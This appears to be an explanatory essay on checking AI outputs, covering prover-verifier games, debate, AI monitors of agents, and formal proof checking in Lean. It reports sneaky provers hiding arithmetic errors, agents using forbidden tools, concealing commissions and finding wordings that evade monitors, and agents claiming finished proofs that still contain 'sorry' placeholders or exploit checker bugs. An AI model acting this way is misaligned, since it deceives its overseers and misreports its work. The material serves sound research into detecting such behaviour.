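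The comparison fairly tests whether an opponent helps, but its questions make debate easy. The answer to a question about a story usually depends on a few passages, which the honest debater can find. An obfuscated argument requires a question on which the honest debater can't find the error, and a test on short stories will rarely include one. The 84% accuracy is also below the OpenAI team's goal of 90%, and it is an average over debaters who may not have tried every dishonest strategy.

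The success of debate also depends on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated this effect for four games in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one, including debate. They measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, even with the best arrangement of intermediate models supervising one another. The rates fell further as the gap grew. These figures are rough because they come from curves fitted to fairly simple games.

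## Training the checker and the generator against each other

A generator that trains against a fixed checker can learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts, as the model trained on human approval did. An obvious response is to retrain the checker on those answers, so that the generator has to find new weaknesses. Ideally, after enough rounds, the generator can reliably pass the checker only by giving correct answers.

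### A game about a blue plus sign

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a game between two neural networks. The prover always argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, whatever the truth, and the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. One question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. Without anyone describing the procedure to them, the networks learned a sensible one in which the prover sends the position of the plus sign and the verifier looks there. If the image has no plus sign, the prover sends the most convincing position it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

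Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the question. Only two guarantee that a stable outcome is a sound checking procedure, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted. In both, the verifier commits to a rule before it learns the question, and the prover then responds to that rule.

If the prover has to commit first, the verifier can use any information in the prover's messages to output "no" when the correct answer is no. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages. The paper calls this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda method of putting out so much material that people can't tell what is true.

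Verifiers trained with cooperative provers were easy to deceive, but those trained in the game resisted deception even when the researchers froze them and optimised messages to deceive them. However, the tasks were small and artificial, and far less varied than ordinary language.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). The task was grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

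Each round has two steps. In the first, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a balanced mix of solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. In the second, a single prover model trains against this verifier in two roles, with different instructions for each. The *helpful* prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the *sneaky* prover earns it for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

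Both models then return to their original state for the next round, so only the collection of examples carries over. The verifier doesn't train for longer in later rounds, so any improvement in it must come from the new examples.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle over the rounds. Early in round 1, when asked how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left, it discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's motives. In round 3, it calculated what two flatmates would each pay for paint. Its only mistake was to divide 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the paint needed from three gallons to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

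GPT-4 graded the solutions in small parts, and in every round it gave the worst part of a wrong solution a very low score. So a larger model could still find these flaws.

### How hard the verifier was to fool

The sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. This could have been because it shared a model with the helpful prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers, with three different rewards, against the verifier from each round. After round 0, none of the attackers could fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4.

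This is a real gain in robustness, but the tests only measured how much effort certain attacks need. An attacker with more steps or a different method might succeed, and the researchers call their tests "far from complete".

The method also needs a verifier of the right size. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar results. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with sentences about introducing useful notation. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

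### Forty-five seconds per solution

The researchers also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 verdicts.

For comparison, OpenAI trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

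People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly with each round. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged solutions from the starting model, which solved far fewer problems. The game therefore let the model improve without making its solutions harder to check than at the start, but it didn't make them easier to check.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the result doesn't show how well people resist deliberate deception. The evidence on deception comes from a flawed pilot study, in which ten contractors had a minute per solution. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, which suggests errors that fool a small model also tend to fool people. But the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

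Retraining the verifier may not be enough to make people more accurate. In another version, the prover had no roles and was rewarded with the verifier's score, much as in RLHF, while the researchers kept retraining the verifier on the prover's outputs. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy, measured in the same flawed pilot, didn't change significantly.

### The accuracy lost to legibility

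Training a model to produce checkable solutions raised its accuracy about half as much as training it only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% and 80%. This difference is called the *legibility tax*, and it gives developers who want the most capable model a reason not to train for checkable solutions.

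Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated this cost, because their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of its solutions were right after a "translator" rewrote them. Their own version of the original game reached only 22.3%.

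That comparison probably makes the translator look better than it is, since the original game lost much less accuracy in OpenAI's experiments. Kim and Lee say their version of the game may have done badly partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test the translations on people. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so about 43% of the translations present a wrong answer that the verifier still has to catch.

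### A second verifier for proofs

A proof has no single number to compare with an answer key, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier model on scores from human experts. The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for a mostly sound proof with minor gaps, and 1 for a complete proof. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score.

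The verifier's reward depended only on how close its predicted score was to the experts' score, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. After this check was added to the verifier's training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the rise may be over-optimisation, because the verifier was trained to raise those ratings.

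The proof generator trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to grade its own proof, and this self-assessment counted for 24% of its reward. It could earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admitted the proof was worthless, but nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. But if the verifier missed a flaw and accepted a wrong proof, the generator earned more by calling the proof perfect than by admitting the flaw.

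As the generator improved, experts took longer to label its proofs. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled them itself. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and any fault it reported had to be confirmed by a majority of the meta-verifier's assessments. A proof with enough confirmed reports got a low score, while one with no confirmed faults counted as correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

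This is a better use of repeated checks than a majority vote on the proof. If each analysis has a 1 in 20 chance of detecting a fault, a majority of 64 analyses would almost never reject the proof, but there is a 96% chance that at least one would detect the fault, provided the analyses are independent. If the model can't detect the fault at all, however, the system labels the proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept others like it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, which is reassuring for the proofs they checked.

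Human experts graded the final competition results. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and eleven of twelve from the 2024 Putnam competition. For each problem, it revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping once a proof passed all 64 checks. The proofs for all the fully solved problems passed every check, and the system could usually identify the faults in the proofs that fell short. But it failed to fully solve only four of the 24 problems, which is too few to estimate how often it would accept a wrong proof.

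Its lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of the team's own problems is weaker evidence, because the system's own verifier graded the answers and the generator had been trained to score well with that verifier.

### A monitor that has to support its accusations

A checker that sees only the final result can't tell whether an AI agent cheated to get it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could use forbidden tools. In one task, agents had to answer questions by searching, but could also look up the correct answers. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the agents soon looked them up almost every time.

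In the researchers' solution, a *monitor* model reads the full record of what the agent did and writes either an accusation or a statement that it found nothing wrong. A verifier then decides whether the monitor is right. If the verifier upholds an accusation, the monitor gets a reward and the agent gets a penalty. The agent and the monitor keep training, but the verifier doesn't change.

Each accusation must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence, and explain how they are connected. A program first checks that the quotations appear in the record. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then decides whether the quotations support the explanation, which is easier than looking for the deception from scratch.

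The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B was also the agent. In the role-playing task, the agent had a hidden goal or mistake and could admit or conceal it.

| Training | Search: correct without forbidden tool | Search: used forbidden tool | Shopping: success without forbidden tools | Role-playing: deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for results only | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 30.9% |
| With an untrained monitor | 37.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% | 96.6% |
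| With a trained monitor | 47.4% | 0.0% | 85.9% | 7.2% |
| With a smaller trained monitor | 47.8% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 5.6% |

Training the monitor clearly helped in the search task. In shopping, the 5.4-point gain is within the margin of error, but the smaller Qwen3-4B agent gained far more, from 14.1% to 79.7%. The smaller monitor's results are encouraging for using weaker models to supervise strong agents, though the larger Qwen3-8B still verified that monitor's accusations.

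With a different fixed monitor, deception in the role-playing task first fell and then rose sharply, because the agent found wordings that got past the monitor and training reinforced them. One agent, which secretly earned commissions on expensive brands, said it recommended them because they were better made.

No human labelled the accusations during training, so training relied on the verifier. Without the program that checked quotations, the verifier upheld about half of the invalid accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool in nearly every search. In the final test of the search and shopping tasks, the researchers could reliably tell whether the agent had used a forbidden tool. For the role-playing task, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to label deception, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

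### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Li and colleagues also prove that training can have the right stable outcome even if the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose a perfect verifier would give a valid accusation a score of c, a correct report of no deception a score of 0, and anything else −c. A right report then always beats a wrong one by at least c. If the real verifier's average score for any given report is off by at most ε, the right report can lose ε and the wrong one can gain ε. Its lead is still at least

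$$c - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is positive as long as ε is less than c/2. The monitor then does best by reporting truthfully. If the penalty for the agent is also large enough to cancel what it gains by deceiving, the agent does best by being honest.

The experiments don't show that real verifiers meet this condition. In the theorem, ε is the verifier's worst error on any possible report, but the paper's estimate of ε uses error rates averaged over many reports. Qwen3-8B rejected 8.8% of valid accusations and upheld 1.9% of invalid ones, from which the researchers estimate ε at 0.176c. If the verifier is wrong more than a quarter of the time on even one kind of accusation, the true ε is above c/2, however rare that kind was in the test. Training a monitor on the verifier's scores rewards it for finding such accusations.

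### The most that any reader can notice

There is also a limit on how well a verifier can do with the information it has, however long it trains. Let P be the distribution of correct outputs and Q the distribution of wrong ones, as they appear to the verifier. Any verifier accepts some set A of possible outputs, so τ = P(A) and f = Q(A). If half of the outputs are correct, its accuracy is

$$\frac{\tau + (1-f)}{2} = \frac{1 + P(A) - Q(A)}{2} \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

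where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest value that P(A) − Q(A) can take for any set A. It is 0 if correct and wrong outputs look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike.

For example, suppose a verifier can notice only how polished an output is.

| Appearance | Share of correct outputs | Share of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 50% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 30% |
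| Clumsy | 20% | 40% |

The verifier can do no better than to accept only the polished outputs, which gives τ = 0.5 and f = 0.3. TV is therefore 0.2, and the highest possible accuracy is 60%. Accepting the ordinary outputs as well raises τ to 0.8 and f to 0.6, so accuracy is still 60%.

A committee whose members all see the same thing has the same limit, because its combined verdict is just another rule for accepting some outputs and rejecting others. Adding members can bring its accuracy closer to 60% but never above it. A grounded check can exceed that limit because it gives the verifier new information. Suppose that correct and wrong papers read exactly alike, but the experiment replicates for 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Repeating the experiment raises the best possible accuracy from 50% to 85%.

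The limit applies to accuracy, so precision can still be high. With a total variation distance of 0.2, a verifier might reach 100% precision by rejecting every wrong output, but it would also reject four-fifths of the correct ones.

In mathematics, the limit doesn't rule out perfect checking in principle. No text is both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, so TV is 1 for a verifier that can follow every step. A small verifier does worse because it can use only the sets A that it can compute, so it misses some of the differences. Training against a sneaky prover can teach it to recognise more of them. But if a paper reports an experiment that nobody ran, its text may not differ in any way from a report of a real one, and then training can't help.

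### What a perfect forgery does to the checker

The same mathematics describes *generative adversarial networks*, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network generates images, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. If P is now the distribution of real images and Q that of generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives an image x a probability of being real of

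$$D^*(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(x) + Q(x)}.$$

Accepting x whenever the probability that it is real is above one half achieves the accuracy limit of (1 + TV)/2. When the generator imitates real images perfectly, P equals Q and the discriminator can only guess. This is the goal when generating realistic images, but a checker meant to catch wrong answers would be useless if it could only guess.

Kirchner and colleagues measured something similar by training a very small discriminator to tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's. The discriminator was nearly perfect by the end of the first round but no better than chance throughout the last. In this setting that was a good result, because the verifier could no longer rely on style as a shortcut, while correct and wrong solutions still differed in their arithmetic.

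Another reward put correctness or incorrectness ahead of being convincing. With this reward, the two provers' styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the verifier had learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

### Judging a source from many samples

People have debated the same limit for detectors of AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) showed that the total variation distance between human and AI text limits how well any detector can perform. If the distance is 0.2, a detector given one random AI text and one random human text can pick out the AI text at most 68% of the time. As models imitate people better, the distance should shrink and detection should get harder.

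Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the distance is rarely exactly zero and that a detector can look at several texts from the same source. The distance between two collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow, so detection becomes possible even when single texts are hard to tell apart.

Both results are correct. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones. Checking a single text for it gives the right verdict 60% of the time. If an account has posted several texts, all by a person or all by an AI, each text can count as one vote. As in Condorcet's theorem, the majority verdict becomes more reliable as the number of texts grows, and with 101 texts it is right about 98% of the time. This works because each vote comes from a different text, whereas a panel's votes all come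 from the same one.

An auditor can estimate how often a source is correct from many outputs without being able to tell whether any particular output is correct. Suppose a source has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 30% are correct, and a feature appears in 60% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. An auditor who knows those two rates can count how often the feature appears and estimate the share of correct outputs to within about five points. But an output with the feature still has only a 39% chance of being correct, and one without it has a 22% chance.

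A detector with known error rates can estimate fairly accurately how many conference reviews are AI-written, but its result for a single reviewer is too unreliable to justify an accusation.

### Opponents, labels and new subjects

The best argument for training the checker is that a fixed one fails predictably. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to get around fixed monitors, sometimes within a single training run. A checker that also learns can at least fix the weaknesses the generator finds, and each fix makes the next attack harder.

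However, the generator may return to old tricks. If it can either invent a citation or hide an arithmetic slip, a verifier retrained only on the latest trick may become worse at catching the other, and the two models can repeat the same cycle. Kirchner and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping examples from earlier rounds, but progress still wasn't always steady. With the reward that left the two styles easy to tell apart, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1.

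A verifier can also learn to resist only one opponent. When Kirchner and colleagues used other kinds of attack to test verifiers trained against a prover without roles, robustness improved in some cases but not in others. Training against several different provers should help, but it can't cover every strategy a future model might find.

True labels are harder to replace. Kirchner and colleagues knew the answer to every training problem. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a common way to avoid labelling each step of a solution by hand. A step counts as correct if a model can continue from it and reach the right final answer within a fixed number of attempts. This saves a great deal of work, but somebody still has to know the final answer, and a wrong step can pass if the model later corrects it or reaches the right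 answer by luck.

The main disagreement is over how well a checker's skill carries over to subjects without labels. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to judge, but the model and the people judged the same kind of word problem. The researchers expect that training on many subjects could help with new ones, but they didn't test this. Training a verifier to spot arithmetic slips doesn't teach it to detect that a medical study lacks a control group.

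Researchers could test this by training on several subjects with known answers and holding out others. They would also have to train new sneaky provers on the held-out subjects, because a verifier that catches ordinary mistakes there may still accept errors from a prover trained to fool it.

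## Machine-written mathematics and formal proof

Researchers need problems with known answers to train a verifier, but a new theorem has no known answer to check against. Mathematicians can instead write its proof in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical papers, some but not all of which had formal proofs.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

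On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by a model it hadn't released. They belong to 372 families of related results, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, calls the manuscripts "a broad range of new mathematical results".

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2.

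OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results took a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, which would be about 156 if each family has one main result. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof might contain errors, promised to fix them and described the manuscripts as raw research data. If two referees each spent 40 hours on every one of the other 216 or so main results, the checking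 would take about 17,000 hours in total.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 others. According to Infobae, outside experts found the errors, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found them in an internal audit.

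Mathematicians have been slow to confirm or reject the rest, partly because there is so much to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him, though a badly written paper can still contain a correct proof.

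### A checker that ignores style

Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, using hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* couldn't certify all of the proof after years of review, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

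For example, suppose an author wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, a = 2m and b = 2n, is even, where m and n are whole numbers. The author must supply a whole number k and show that a + b = 2k. The author chooses k = m + n and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the author applied the rule correctly and that the result matches the statement. If the author had chosen k = m + n + 1, no rule would give the required equation, and the kernel would reject the proof.

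Real proofs can have millions of such steps, but the kernel checks every one in the same way. The author, the notation and the confidence of the prose do not affect the result, so a generator gains nothing from sounding convincing. Because the kernel checks every step, it also rejects the obfuscated arguments that defeat a judge who can check only 20 steps in a thousand. As *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, people can therefore use a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" without trusting it.

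The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science (*Proof by intimidation*) that requiring AI to write its output in a formal language "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but wrong proofs.

The drawback of formal proof checking is a low true acceptance rate. The kernel rejects any correct proof that nobody has written out in full, and writing one out can be harder than finding the original argument.

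Machine checking can also handle proofs too long for a person to read in practice. More recently, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. He supplied about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person about 24 working years to read at ten seconds a line. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

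### Proving the wrong statement

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they read it, criticise it and use it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply that argument to OpenAI's release in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They object that the formal statement may be wrong, that the checker itself needs checking, and that a proof nobody can read is of little use.

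The worry about statements is easy to illustrate with the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. One way to say this formally is

$$\text{for every } N \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that } p > N \textbf{ and } p,\ p+2 \text{ are prime.}$$

Suppose the author instead writes

$$\text{for every } N \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that, } \textbf{if } p > N, \textbf{ then } p,\ p+2 \text{ are prime.}$$

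The two statements can differ by a single symbol in formal notation. But anyone can prove the second one immediately by choosing p = N, because "p > N" is then false, which makes the whole "if" statement true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the proof establishes nothing about twin primes.

Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a question with one that is easier to prove but not equivalent. Rewarding a model for finished proofs gives it an incentive to do this.

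The mistake can also be in a definition. If someone defines a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, then 1 is prime, and every theorem that uses the definition is about a slightly different set of numbers. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The formula holds for the solids Euler had in mind, but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to work out a definition that excluded such cases.

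That example also counts against them, because Euler's readers had the same problem with the definitions in an ordinary proof. A formal proof at least forces the author to write the definition down. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, refining the definitions will never end with a finding that no problems remain. This is hard to reconcile with the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists among completed formal proofs.

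The best reply to the objection is that a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. OpenAI published ten results in August, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a 249-page release with a Lean proof for every result. Someone who trusts the checker only has to read the formal statements and the definitions behind them.

However, people still have to do that reading. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why a program can't take it over completely. A program could only check that a formal statement matches an informal question if it had a formal version of the question, and somebody would have to check that version too. Eventually a person has to judge whether the symbols mean what was intended.

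The reading can also be long. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a deep result connecting algebra and number theory. It notes, in a section on the gap between what people meant and what they formalised, that such projects are now too large for any one person to read and check in full. A definition that thousands of other proofs already use is fairly safe, because a mistake would probably have shown up somewhere, but one that an AI system wrote last week for a single theorem hasn't been tested in that way.

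An author can test a formal statement by proving easy facts that should follow from it, for example that 2 and 3 are prime and 1 is not. Two people can also write the statement separately and ask for a proof that their versions are equivalent. In the twin prime example, nobody could prove the two versions equivalent without proving the conjecture itself, so the mismatch would be noticed. But if both people misread the question in the same way, their versions will agree.

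### Extra axioms and bugs in the checker

Even when a theorem is stated correctly, its proof can still rest on something unproved. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which is useful for unfinished work, or add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who adds the desired theorem as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line.

AI agents can end up using these crude tricks without planning to cheat. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes early experiments in which a script kept asking an agent to continue until the agent reported that it was done. An imperfect agent could report this while "sorry" still stood in for parts of the proof. The remedy is to ignore the agent's report, run the checker on a machine the agent can't reach, and look at the list of axioms the proof used.

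The checker can have bugs of its own. DeMillo and Lipton describe a summer in which AI agents and other automated tools exposed a series of them in Lean. Lean's kernel accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known question about a simple procedure for whole numbers. In other attacks, false axioms got past the commands that are meant to list them. (DeMillo and Lipton credit their account of the bugs to Tao, but Hales wrote the post they cite, as a guest on Tao's blog.)

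They conclude that formal proof only moves the need for trust. A mathematician still has to trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. Because a single false statement in a formal system can be used to prove anything, one undetected flaw in a shared library could make everything that depends on it unreliable.

Part of this list is wrong. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of where it came from. Errors in the translation produce either an invalid proof, which the kernel rejects, or a wrong statement, which is the problem already discussed. The withdrawn manuscripts, which DeMillo and Lipton cite as evidence of a fragile pipeline, are weak evidence about Lean unless they had Lean proofs. They presumably didn't, because a kernel catches mistakes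 like a wrong sign.

Bugs in the kernel and the software below it are a concern. The usual safeguard is to run several kernels, written in different programming languages, on the assumption that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. DeMillo and Lipton report that this failed at least once, when an independent checker called Nanoda missed the same errors as Lean's kernel. They attribute the failure to shared blind spots in the design. Checkers with a common design can have correlated errors, just as AI judges do.

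Bugs in a proof checker matter more when a model is rewarded for producing proofs that the checker accepts. A bug that no human author would hit by accident in a lifetime can become the easiest way for a model to earn that reward over millions of attempts.

Still, a bug in a checker is much easier to deal with than a bias in a group of referees. Once programmers have fixed the bug, they can run every old proof through the new version and see which ones fail. That takes some computing time, but nobody can rerun fifty years of peer review. Referees also miss errors, and Buzzard took up formal proof because he was worried about mistakes in human mathematics.

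### What an unreadable proof is good for

In their last objection, DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it, even if the statement is right and the checker is flawless. They think people value proofs for the ideas they can reuse elsewhere. If people can't read a checked proof, they learn only that it passed.

This seems right as a point about understanding, and many supporters of formal proof would agree. Tao said in a lecture three days after the release that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes claims verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

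But knowing reliably whether a proof is correct can be very useful, even without learning anything else from it. A mathematician deciding whether to spend three months studying a 200-page paper would first like to know that it isn't wrong. Many published theorems also have the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then X". DeMillo and Lipton reply, correctly, that such a theorem remains valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. But people can rely on X itself only once somebody has proved the hypothesis, and an unreadable proof would be enough for that.

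They propose their own test, in which an AI company chooses one theorem, submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sends someone who can explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience. This would put the company's reputation at risk, much as a deposit puts a bug reporter's money at risk, and would discourage mass submissions.

An hour of questions from specialists could well expose a wrong definition, but it is unlikely to expose one wrong sign on page 140, which the kernel would find. The two checks therefore work best together, and DeMillo and Lipton's paper doesn't rule that out. They say they don't want to outlaw Lean proofs any more than they would outlaw long, boring calculations.

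### First Proof

Most proofs in research mathematics are written in ordinary language rather than formalized, so somebody has to judge them. An exercise called First Proof, which began in early 2026, tests how well AI systems can write such proofs. It consists of ten research-level problems from leading experts in different fields. The experts had already solved them, though at least a couple had been open for years before that.

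The First Proof problems each require a complete argument in a specialised area, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published the model's attempts. According to OKDiario's *Los matemáticos avisan*, OpenAI later concluded that one attempt was wrong and that it had controlled the process less tightly than intended.

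A few experts can read every attempt at ten problems, but they can't read thousands of attempts, so they need a way to decide which to read first.

### Voting on one error at a time

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so the method limits the share of them that the verifier may reject, say to 5%, and then rejects as many wrong ones as possible. This means keeping τ at or above 0.95 while making f as small as possible. Human experts read the solutions that remain.

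Simply asking a model for more votes on the whole solution soon stopped helping, because some wrong solutions fooled it from the start. Nie and colleagues' idea is that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. Their method works in two stages:

- A *proposer* reads the solution for errors, first as a whole, then in halves, then in quarters. That gives up to seven searches per solution. In each search, the model sees the full text but concentrates on one part.
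- A *validator* receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.

A solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any proposed error received. The method rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold, so one confirmed error is enough even if the rest looks fine. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a similar rule.

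Nie and colleagues tested this with two fairly weak models, so that the models could not reliably solve the problems. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when the method could reject at most 5% of correct ones.

| Source of the solutions | 16 votes on the whole solution | Proposed errors, then votes | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
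| Hard2Verify, competition-level problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The figures for the Putnam competition may overstate how well the trained validator works. The correct solutions were official ones, while the wrong ones came from AI models, so the validator could have learned to recognise the style of official solutions. In Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the correct and the wrong solutions, the training didn't help. The researchers also picked each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. A user with new problems would have to set the threshold in advance, using solutions known to be correct.

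Suppose experts receive 1,000 attempts at First Proof problems, of which 50 are correct. Both methods pass about 47 or 48 of the correct ones. Voting on whole solutions also passes 609 wrong ones, while the new method rejects 58% of the wrong ones and passes 399. If each review takes ten hours, the new method saves the experts 2,100 hours. But the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises only from about 7% to about 11%, so the experts still spend most of their time on wrong proofs.

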